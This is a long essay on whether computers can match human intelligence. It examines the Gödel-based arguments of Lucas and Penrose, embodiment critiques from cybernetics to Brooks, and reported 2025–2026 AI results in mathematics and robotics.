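The exact version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem sets three conditions on a formal system, F. An algorithm must be able to decide whether any given sentence is an axiom of F. F must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation. F must also include Robinson arithmetic, or be able to translate it into its own terms. Robinson arithmetic consists of seven simple axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. If F meets all three conditions, its language contains a sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove.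 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that anyone with a description of F can find such a sentence mechanically.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would also prove "F proves G", because checking a proof is a calculation that F can carry out. But "F proves G" is the negation of G, so F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, which means G is true.

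Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency to show that F can't disprove G either. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for the stronger assumption by using a more complicated sentence.

Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. If F includes a little more arithmetic, the reasoning above can be formalised in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it can't do. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

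The first theorem is about what can be proved within a particular system, though people often take it to mean that some truths are beyond all proof. You can always add G to F as a new axiom, and the enlarged system then proves G in one line. But the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does every later system extended this way.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, directed his argument at what he called the "cybernetical machine", an apparatus that follows a definite set of rules. It has five steps:

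- If a mathematician's mind is such a machine, some formal system F proves exactly the truths of arithmetic that the mathematician can establish.
- F is consistent.
- The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true.
- F can't prove that sentence.
- So the mathematician can establish something that F can't prove, and is not that machine.

Lucas meant his argument to apply to any formal system, so he concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and Lucas finds a truth it can't produce. If the opponent improves the machine, Lucas finds a truth that the new one can't produce.

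A machine could also do what Lucas does and add Gödel sentences to its own axioms, one after another for ever. Lucas replied that a person could describe the whole infinite series by a rule and find a Gödel sentence for that as well. He was right about the first infinite series, but the machine can add that sentence too and start another series. To stay ahead, the person has to describe more and more complicated series and recognise each description as sound. Lucas believed that "the mind always has the last word", but nobody has shown that people can always do this.

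Years later, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained why he hadn't used a similar theorem of Turing's, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. He thought Gödel's theorem offered more because it raises questions about truth. Penrose did use a version of Turing's reasoning in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and that version is the clearest form of the argument.

We can number all the computations that take one whole number as input. Some never halt, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of eight even numbers. Suppose that a procedure, A, contains every method mathematicians have for recognising that a computation will never halt. Given two numbers, *q* and *n*, A halts only if computation *q* never halts on input *n*.

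If you give A the same number twice, it becomes a computation on one number, so it is on the list, say at number *k*. Running A on *k* and *k* is then the same as running computation *k* on *k*. If this computation halted, that would show that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So it never halts. We have just worked this out, but A can't show it, because it could do so only by halting.

The reasoning assumes that A is sound, meaning that it never halts when it shouldn't. Penrose therefore concluded that mathematicians don't use an algorithm they could know to be sound.

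### Fallible people and unknown machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing had already answered the general form of this objection. He wrote that people often give wrong answers too, and that we shouldn't be very pleased at finding a question that one machine can't answer correctly, because another machine might. Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, and that one difference, however trivial, is enough to show they are not the same.

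Turing's point about mistakes is harder to answer. He argued in a 1947 lecture that such theorems limit only machines that never make mistakes, and don't show how intelligent a fallible machine might be. A computer can follow its rules perfectly and still make contradictory claims, as when a language model does its arithmetic correctly but gives two incompatible answers to the same question. If we treat everything it asserts as its theorems, the system is inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it.

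Lucas thought that people, unlike inconsistent machines, withdraw a claim once they notice that it leads to a contradiction. But a program can do that too. The logicians Carl Hempel and Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine still follows definite rules, so Gödel's method would apply to it too.

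That answer overlooks a condition of Gödel's theorem, which applies only to claims that can be listed mechanically. Putnam showed in 1965 that there need not be a mechanical way to list the claims that a machine of this kind will keep for good. However long you watch the machine, you may not know whether it will withdraw a particular claim tomorrow.

Putnam had attacked the third step in a 1960 paper, before Lucas published. He pointed out that a person can prove only that if a machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and they are unlikely to know this if the machine is very complicated. In 1986 the computer scientist Natarajan Shankar had a theorem-proving program check a full proof of Gödel's first theorem, so following Gödel's reasoning doesn't require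 anything that a machine lacks.

We often have good reason to believe that a simple system is consistent, because we understand what its axioms mean and they look true. But nobody could look at a formal system that captured everything a mathematician can do and see that it was consistent. Even if its description needed only one symbol for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ or more connections, reading it at one symbol a second would take over three million years.

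Kolmogorov made a related criticism in his 1961 lecture, which Berg and colleagues reprinted. He said the argument idealises thought so much that it would also show that people can't think. It assumes that a person can correctly answer any question, even one stated informally, and carry out formal calculations of any length, which no real person can do. To do this, he joked, humanity would have to settle other star systems, spread its calculations through infinite space and hand them down to its descendants.

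Lucas can reply that he is idealising both sides, since the formal system also has unlimited time and paper. That is fair, but he is then comparing an ideal mathematician with an ideal machine. If actual mathematicians can establish only a limited number of truths in their lifetimes, some machine could produce all of those truths.

The argument supports only a weaker conclusion than Lucas wanted. If you are a consistent machine, you can't both know which machine you are and prove that it is consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in 1967, and it is compatible with our being machines. Gödel was cautious in public. In a 1951 lecture he said his results imply that the mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or that there are questions about whole numbers we can't answer even in principle, or both. He was inclined to believe the first, but he didn't claim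 to have proved it.

### Penrose's answers

Penrose knew most of these objections and devoted much of *Shadows of the Mind* to them. He accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but they can recognise one when somebody points it out, so he thought it was enough to consider what they would regard as unassailable after careful checking. However, careful checking has failed before, and not only by missing slips in calculation. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege took it to be a basic law of logic that every property defines a collection, and nine years later Bertrand Russell showed him that this leads to a contradiction.

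Perhaps our mathematical algorithm is sound but so complicated that we could never know it. Penrose could not believe that evolution would have produced such an algorithm, because skill at advanced mathematics was no help to hunter-gatherers. But natural selection might have favoured a general ability to reason about plans, tools and other people, which mathematicians later put to a new use. Penrose preferred to say that evolution had selected a general capacity to understand, but that explanation works equally well if the capacity is computational.

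Penrose then considered a robot that learns its mathematics. Its builders would know the learning rules and could in principle simulate its teachers and surroundings too. He argued that the whole process would then be an algorithm that we could know, and that the robot could find the Gödel sentence for its own most careful claims. The flaw in this argument is that knowing an algorithm is much easier than knowing that it is sound, as modern AI shows. Engineers at AI companies have the complete code that trains a language model, but they can't show that the finished model will never assert something false.

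Many readers missed another of Penrose's arguments, which needs no separate proof that F is consistent. Suppose that I am F. I am certain that my own methods are sound, so F must be sound. It remains sound if I add the assumption that I am F, so I can see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But I reached that result using only F and the assumption, so the enlarged system has proved its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible. Therefore I am not F.

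Reviewing the book in 1995, Chalmers argued that the flaw was the premise that a reasoner is certain of its own soundness. He argued that this certainty leads to a contradiction even if the reasoner does not assume it is a machine. If he is right, the argument gives people and machines the same reason not to be too sure of their own reliability.

### How little the argument would rule out

If all these replies fail and Lucas is right, then strong AI is false, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. The article defines strong AI as the view that people could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. The conclusion follows if "the same" means every human ability. But a machine that could not prove its own Gödel sentence could still outperform people in every profession.

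Lucas conceded that the question the machine cannot answer is "niggling, even trivial", and he expected that people would one day build machines that outdo human minds in many ways. He also accepted that we might create something out of silicon with a mind of its own, though he would no longer have called it a machine.

Most intellectual work, such as diagnosing an illness or drafting a contract, doesn't involve proving the consistency of one's own methods, so the limit set by Gödel's theorem doesn't affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard axioms of set theory are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, and a computer can use those axioms as well as a person can. The theorem doesn't apply to some parts of mathematics, including the elementary theory of Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. An algorithm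 can in principle settle every question in either of these.

Incompleteness does affect some natural questions. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers, which grow enormously at first, always reach zero eventually. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can't prove this. But Goodstein's proof works in set theory, so a machine that uses set theory can prove the result too.

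Penrose claimed much more than a difference over one sentence. He believed that human understanding in general is not computational, and that computers would show this by blundering where understanding matters. He gave the example of a chess position in which a wall of pawns keeps White completely safe. Any moderately good player can see that White should leave the wall alone, but the chess computer Deep Thought used one of the pawns to capture a rook, which opened the wall and lost the game. If Penrose were right, machines should do badly at mathematics that needs new ideas, a prediction we can check.

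### What machines have proved

The research group Epoch AI runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected the benchmark after errors turned up in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), has 43 problems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on this set in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but faulty questions can't explain most of a gap that large.

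A benchmark of this kind checks only final answers, which are already known. Open problems are a harder test. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof by one of its models. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten more long-standing problems.

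In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with a smooth flow developing a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model found the proof in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but described the result as controversial. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said only that the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof needed examination,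 as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports.

OpenAI released this proof as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. That check is very reliable for the statement written in Lean, but people still have to make sure that it is the statement they care about and that the paper gives the same proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

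On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems, or roughly one group for every 11 problems the model tried. A typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but a company representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

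Errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 are a small fraction of the total, but nobody yet knows how many errors remain in manuscripts that lack a Lean proof.

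It is also hard to tell how much of the work the model did alone. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate its results.

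Three further claims followed on 26 October. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out. According to OpenAI, the proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Another is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which sets a minimum time for an algorithm to solve certain logical puzzles. The disproof has a public Lean version, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining it. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they stress their involvement doesn't certify the result.

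The model's remaining claim is to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind much of particle physics, exists as exact mathematics. This is half of another Millennium problem. On 10 November a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the statement in Lean corresponds to the problem. The Lean proof is about a million lines long. The committee doesn't claim to understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI hasn't released.

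None of this refutes Lucas's or Penrose's logical point. Lean is a formal system, somewhat stronger than the usual axioms of set theory, and if it is consistent, there are truths of arithmetic that it can't prove. A model that proves a thousand new theorems in Lean still hasn't proved Lean's Gödel sentence. Penrose could say that people see why Lean is trustworthy and that the model merely uses it.

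But the results are strong evidence against the broader claim that computers lack whatever mathematicians need to solve hard problems. Even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, a machine-checked proof of one famous open problem is enough to show that a program can do original mathematics at a high level. Bishop might answer that the program did it without insight. But that would mean a machine can do research mathematics without insight, so lacking insight is no obstacle to the capability claim.

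Besides finding proofs, however, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and explain the answers so that others can build on them. Many of them complain that the new papers are nearly impossible to read. The Yang–Mills proof also drew on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, thinks a solution to the other half of the problem is probably far off because there is no comparable earlier work to start from. He may be right about today's models, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that later ones will have the same limits.

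## The objection that intelligence needs a body and a world

A machine without a body should do best at work like mathematics, which doesn't require handling objects or dealing with people. Some critics therefore think that success in mathematics is a poor guide to the rest of intelligence, which they think grew out of moving about, handling things and living among other people. Many of them took their arguments from cybernetics, which had also supplied the case for thinking machines. A few deny that machines can be intelligent at all, but most object only to one way of building them.

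### Grey Walter's tortoises

In the late 1940s Walter, the Ratio Club's robot builder, made two small three-wheeled machines in Bristol and named them Elmer and Elsie. People called them tortoises because of their shells. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* traces them to Walter's theories of the brain. Walter thought that a brain's abilities depend less on how many cells it has than on how richly those cells are connected, so he gave each tortoise the equivalent of two cells and watched what it did.

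*The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes how the tortoises were built. Each had two valves (the electronic amplifiers of the day), one motor for driving and another for steering, a photocell that faced the same way as the front wheel, and a shell that closed a switch when it hit something. In the dark the steering motor kept turning, so the tortoise wandered in loops while its photocell swept the room. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove towards it. A very bright light started the steering again, and the tortoise swerved away. After a bump, the circuit alternated between pushing and turning until the tortoise got free.

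The tortoise's hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp. The tortoise avoided the lamp when its battery was full. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the lamp attracted the tortoise and it returned to the hutch to recharge. No part of the circuit represented the room, the hutch or hunger. The behaviour came from a simple machine and its surroundings acting on each other.

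A small light on the tortoise came on whenever it was steering. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the reflected light and stopped the steering, which switched the light off. The steering then resumed, the light came back on, and the cycle repeated. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* quotes Walter's description of the robot "jigging like a clumsy narcissus" and his remark that in an animal such behaviour might count as evidence of some self-awareness. The circuit explains the jig without self-awareness, so the behaviour better illustrates how easily an observer can read too much into what a machine does.

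Walter sided with those who thought machines could match human intelligence, and his robot tortoises don't count against that view. But if two valves and a lamp can produce such lifelike behaviour, perhaps much of what we call intelligence isn't reasoning, and a program that only reasons lacks it.

### Living systems that produce themselves

The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana reached a more radical conclusion by studying frogs. In 1959 he, McCulloch, Pitts and Jerome Lettvin reported that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond to small, dark, moving objects and ignore still ones. This helps the frog catch flies, but a frog surrounded by dead flies will starve. Maturana came to think that outside events only trigger changes in the nervous system, and that the system's own structure determines what those changes are. In his view, the eye doesn't send the brain a picture of the world.

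In the early 1970s Maturana and his former student Francisco Varela built a theory of life on this idea. A living cell makes itself, whereas a car factory makes only cars. The cell's chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to go on. Maturana and Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. They defined cognition as whatever a living system does to keep itself going in its surroundings, which means that a bacterium has cognition and a chess program doesn't.

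They later illustrated the point with a man who has spent his whole life inside a submarine. Someone on the shore watches him surface and congratulates him on avoiding the reefs. He has never heard of reefs and was only pulling levers to keep certain dials in certain positions. Only the observer's description of what he did includes reefs. Second-order cybernetics got its name from this attention to who is describing.

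The submarine example resembles the Chinese Room, but Maturana and Varela drew a different conclusion from it. The navigator steers perfectly well without a picture of the reefs, so a system can act intelligently without representing the world. They also called living systems machines, and dismissed as nonsense the fear that people might one day design one. Their theory therefore doesn't rule out an intelligent machine. Under their theory, a computer has no cognition, but only because they defined cognition in terms of staying alive, and that definition doesn't limit what a computer can do.

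Roboticists have often adopted this tradition's emphasis on action but left out the living body. Nasuto and Bishop agree with Searle's answer to the robot reply, and add that anyone who credits such a robot with understanding should credit a modern car with it too. They also ask why matching a movement with a sensation should produce understanding if matching a sight with a sound doesn't. These are good objections to roboticists who claim to have answered Searle, but like Seth's argument that consciousness may depend on living regulation, they don't bear on how well the robot works.

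### Winograd and Flores

Terry Winograd finished SHRDLU, one of the most admired programs of the symbolic era of AI, at MIT around 1970. It took instructions in ordinary English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, moved the blocks and answered questions about why it had done so. By 1986 Winograd had rejected the symbolic approach. He wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister who had brought a British cyberneticist to Santiago to help manage the national economy by computer.

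Winograd and Flores combined Maturana's biology with the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, who thought that our basic way of dealing with things is to use them rather than think about them. A carpenter at work doesn't consider the hammer's properties until it breaks. A programmer, by contrast, has to decide in advance which objects and properties exist for the program. SHRDLU stored only the colour, shape and position of each block, and had no way to detect that anything else mattered.

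Winograd and Flores give the example of a person who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The answer is yes, but it refers to the water in the cells of an aubergine, which is useless to someone who is thirsty. A programmer could add a rule about drinking, but a cook worried about damp or a chemist worried about a reaction would each need another rule, and no list covers every purpose people might have. They concluded that nobody could program a computer to be intelligent, and that designers should build tools to help people work together.

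This conclusion is about computers in general, so it denies the capability claim for them. But the argument is strongest against machines whose categories a programmer has fixed, such as SHRDLU and even Samuel's checkers program, which learned how to weigh its 38 features but not how to invent a new one. A language model acquires its categories through training, and current models normally interpret the question about the refrigerator as a question about something to drink. Whether a model that has never been thirsty understands the question is Searle's dispute again. The complaint in 1986 was instead that the computer's answer would be useless.

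### Brooks and the layered robot

Brooks drew a more practical lesson from Walter's kind of machine. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that AI had started with the wrong part of intelligence. Single-celled life appeared about three and a half billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving around and reacting to a changing world must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can do both.

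Brooks built his robots in layers. In one robot, the lowest layer used sonar to avoid obstacles. A second layer made the robot wander by picking a new direction every few seconds, and a third made it look for distant places and head for them. Each layer connected sensors directly to motors and worked without the layers above it. Brooks liked to say that the world is its own best model, so the robot looked again instead of keeping a central map up to date.

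Brooks's argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because how long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Engineers have built radios, for example, which never evolved at all. In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the philosopher David Kirsh replied that the layers of reactions used in Brooks's robots work when everything relevant can be sensed, but that much human behaviour depends on things that are absent, such as next week's train. The history of Brooks's company, iRobot, tends to support Kirsh. Its early Roomba vacuum cleaners bounced around a room without a map, but its better models have made one since 2015.

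Brooks believed that machines could be intelligent, and he wanted to build robots that people would accept as intelligent beings in their own right. A chapter in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel that included Brooks, takes a similar view. It argues that an agent can't learn how to act just by reading or watching, and that common sense can come only from interaction. It also finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to robots that match or surpass people.

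### Thought as a social activity

The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov thought that even a robot with a body would lack what thought most requires, a society. *The philosophical disability of reason* sets out the case he made in the 1960s and 1970s against cyberneticists who wanted to treat thinking as something a brain or a network does. Ilyenkov held that thought takes place between people, in their work, tools, language and institutions, and that an individual brain is only one of its organs. Engineers would therefore have to build an entire civilisation of machines, independent of the human one, to create an artificial mind.

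His favourite evidence was a school near Moscow for children who could neither see nor hear. One pupil, Alexander Suvorov, went on to graduate from Moscow University and take a doctorate in psychology. When a student asked him how his mind could have developed without working senses, he replied that he saw and heard with the eyes of all his friends and all humankind. (He had lost his sight at about three and his hearing at about nine, so he had begun life with both.)

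Ilyenkov also thought that people think by working through contradictions, whereas an algorithm can only resolve or remove them. He mocked the algorithmic approach in a story about a society of machines. One of them, a "thinking ear", learns to hear every sound on the planet, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines build a Black Box that swallows every contradiction to deal with such problems, and eventually cut off their inventor's head because he thinks too much.

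Language models have seriously weakened the argument about contradiction, since they contradict themselves and keep working. They have weakened the argument about society less, because they owe nearly everything they can do to what people have written and so don't show that a machine could become intelligent on its own. But the capability claim never required that, and a child raised alone would not become intelligent either. If society's contribution can pass through text, engineers don't need a second civilisation, because they can train machines on the products of this one. Ilyenkov considered AI an indispensable technical aid to thought but denied that it could be an independent thinker.

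In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction between a creature and its surroundings, so a program confined to a computer could not make itself more and more intelligent just by thinking. He still expected superhuman intelligence to emerge, but from people, computers and other technology as they form a single network, which he called the Global Brain.

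In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers answers that if a body and a culture are essential, engineers can provide them by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems. They could also simulate the surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more computing power. Heylighen had suggested that an AI without values would lose direction and stop improving, and that values need a rich environment. Chalmers points out that this worry doesn't apply to an AI that has such an environment.

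This reply answers the claim of impossibility, though a machine that learns from the world still has to wait for results, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. The AI systems of 2026 also search the internet, run programs and talk with hundreds of millions of people, so they look more like parts of Heylighen's network than like the isolated program he attacked.

### What today's sceptics think language models lack

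Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start his own company. He thinks that machines will surpass people, but not through language models, which he says lack an understanding of the physical world, a lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan.

LeCun supports this by comparing amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child's brain has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. That is roughly the amount of text in the training data of a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He therefore thinks text is far too limited a source. But counting bytes doesn't measure what a learner gets from them. People blind from birth receive almost nothing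 through the optic nerves, and hearing and touch supply much less data, yet they become as intelligent as anybody else.

He also argues that errors accumulate, so long answers should almost always fail. Suppose each word a model produces has a 1 per cent chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course. An answer of 100 words then has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying on course, and one of 1,000 words has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that errors are irretrievable is wrong for current models, which often notice a mistake and go back. They now write many thousands of words of working on a hard problem and still reach the right answer.

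LeCun's alternative is a machine with a world model, which predicts the results of the machine's actions. Nobody can predict how every leaf will move in a video of a tree in the wind, so his networks learn to predict a summary of the next scene instead of its pixels. A planner then tries out possible actions inside the model and chooses those with the best predicted result. Cybernetics has a similar idea. Husbands and colleagues recount that the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the brain builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events.

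Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, mainly because they don't reason reliably. In 2025 he pointed to language models that could recite the rules of chess but still made illegal moves. An ordinary chess program can't make illegal moves, because it keeps an exact record of where every piece is. Marcus wants hybrid systems that use neural networks to recognise patterns, and explicit rules, records and models of the world for work that has to be exact.

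*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, seemed to support Marcus. It tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A stack of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. The models did well on short stacks but failed completely on tall ones, even when the researchers gave them the method. Critics replied that the test required the models to write out every move, which few people could do without a mistake, and that a model allowed to write a program can solve a stack of any height in a few lines of code. Marcus can fairly answer that a neural network that uses a program for exact work is the hybrid he recommended.

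Another gap is continual learning, which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers decisive. A language model can consult its notes or the earlier part of a conversation, but its weights normally stay fixed after training, even over a thousand days of office work. Companies can retrain it, but a network that learns new material tends to lose some of the old, a problem researchers described in 1989. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Silver and Sutton, proposes systems that keep learning from the results of their actions in the world, as Ashby proposed for a chess-playing machine.

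All three men are criticising a method, and none of them thinks that machines can't match people. LeCun and Sutton are both trying to build machines that do.

### The survey of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its community about the same question for its report. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that more computing power and data would turn current models into AGI. The survey question was broader, asking about "scaling up current AI approaches". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows this to one approach, language models.

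AAAI reports that 475 people took part, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a corporate research group, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on, so the 76 per cent figure may be based on fewer than 475 people. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as a person, a view close to Marcus's.

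The result is good evidence of what academic AI researchers believed at the time, but weaker evidence that they were right, because few of them were building the largest models and the panel had finished its work by the spring of 2025. It also does not show that they rejected the capability claim, since someone can think that scaling will fail and still expect another method to succeed within ten years. It is hard to say which side later progress supports, because companies combined scaling with training models to reason at length and to use tools, and respondents may or may not have counted these as current approaches.

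### What models have learned from text and video

Researchers can test whether a network can acquire a world model from sequences of symbols. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network on games of Othello, written only as lists of moves, with no description of the board. It learned to suggest legal moves almost without error, and the researchers could read the state of each square from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network suggested moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had formed a model of the board and was using it.

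A network can also perform well with a bad model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in New York. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers was absurd, with roads that ran through the middle of other blocks. When the researchers forced a detour at 1 per cent of the turns, one network's success rate fell to about two-thirds. This is the strongest evidence for LeCun and Marcus, because the fault was invisible until something unusual happened, and unusual events are common outside a laboratory.

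Results for video are also mixed. Meta's *IntPhys 2* (2025) tested models on pairs of clips in which one breaks the laws of physics, for instance because an object vanishes behind a screen. People spotted the impossible clip almost every time, while most models did little better than guessing. LeCun's own approach has been more useful. His former colleagues at Meta trained a world model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video and then on just 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then plan the arm's movements in laboratories it had not been trained on, and it picked up and moved a cup or a box in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. The model learned mostly by watching, which counts against the view that an agent must learn everything by acting, though it did need the 62 hours of robot recordings.

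### What robots could do in 2025 and 2026

Many robot builders start from a language model that also accepts pictures and train it further until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into arm movements. This lets the robot use what the model learned from the web, such as what a dishcloth looks like.

In tests from 2025, AI-controlled robots fell far short of people at household tasks. In *Butter-Bench*, the company Andon Labs had language models direct a wheeled robot through the steps of fetching butter in an office. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, compared with 95 per cent for people controlling the same robot. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots attempted 50 household chores in a realistic simulation, many of them several minutes long. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished work.

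The results reported in 2026 are better, but they come from companies that chose their own tasks. Generalist said in April that its robots succeeded 99 per cent of the time at short jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about an hour of robot data for each job, up from 64 per cent for its earlier systems. The same month, Physical Intelligence asked a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a machine that barely appeared in its training data. The robot succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts at first, and in 95 per cent after the team spent half an hour improving the wording of the instructions. It could therefore already make the necessary movements, and better instructions were enough to produce them, which counts against the view that language contributes little to action.

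Driving is the most thoroughly tested case. By the end of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis gave around 450,000 paid rides a week. The company reported that, in 127 million miles of driving, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The cars operate only in areas that Waymo has mapped, and staff can advise them remotely when they get stuck. Robots have also improved quickly at walking and running. The winning robot in Beijing's half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025, and a year later the winner took just over 50 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance.

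Dexterity is harder to achieve. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks noted that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and that a person with numbed fingertips takes about four times as long to light a match. A robot that learns from videos of people's hands gets no information about touch. Brooks expects companies that rely on such videos to fail, but he does not think dexterous robots are impossible. The results with boxes and phones suggest that robots can do more without a sense of touch than he thought, but nobody has yet shown a robot that can do up a child's coat.

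### How the predictions have fared

LeCun and Marcus have both predicted things that language models would fail to do. Marcus made his predictions in an essay shortly before GPT-4 appeared and in a list of tasks he offered Elon Musk as the basis for a bet.

| Prediction | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model that learns only from text will never know that an object on a table moves when you push the table | LeCun, January 2022 | Failed within a year |
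| GPT-4 will still make things up | Marcus, December 2022 | Held, and later models still do |
| Other programs won't be able to depend on GPT-4's output | Marcus, December 2022 | Largely held for GPT-4, but failed for its successors |
| In five years nobody sensible will use models of this type | LeCun, 2023 | Due in 2028, but the industry still depends on them |
| In 2029 no AI will be able to turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Marcus, 2022 | Close to failing |
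| In 2029 no AI will be a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Marcus, 2022 | Holding |

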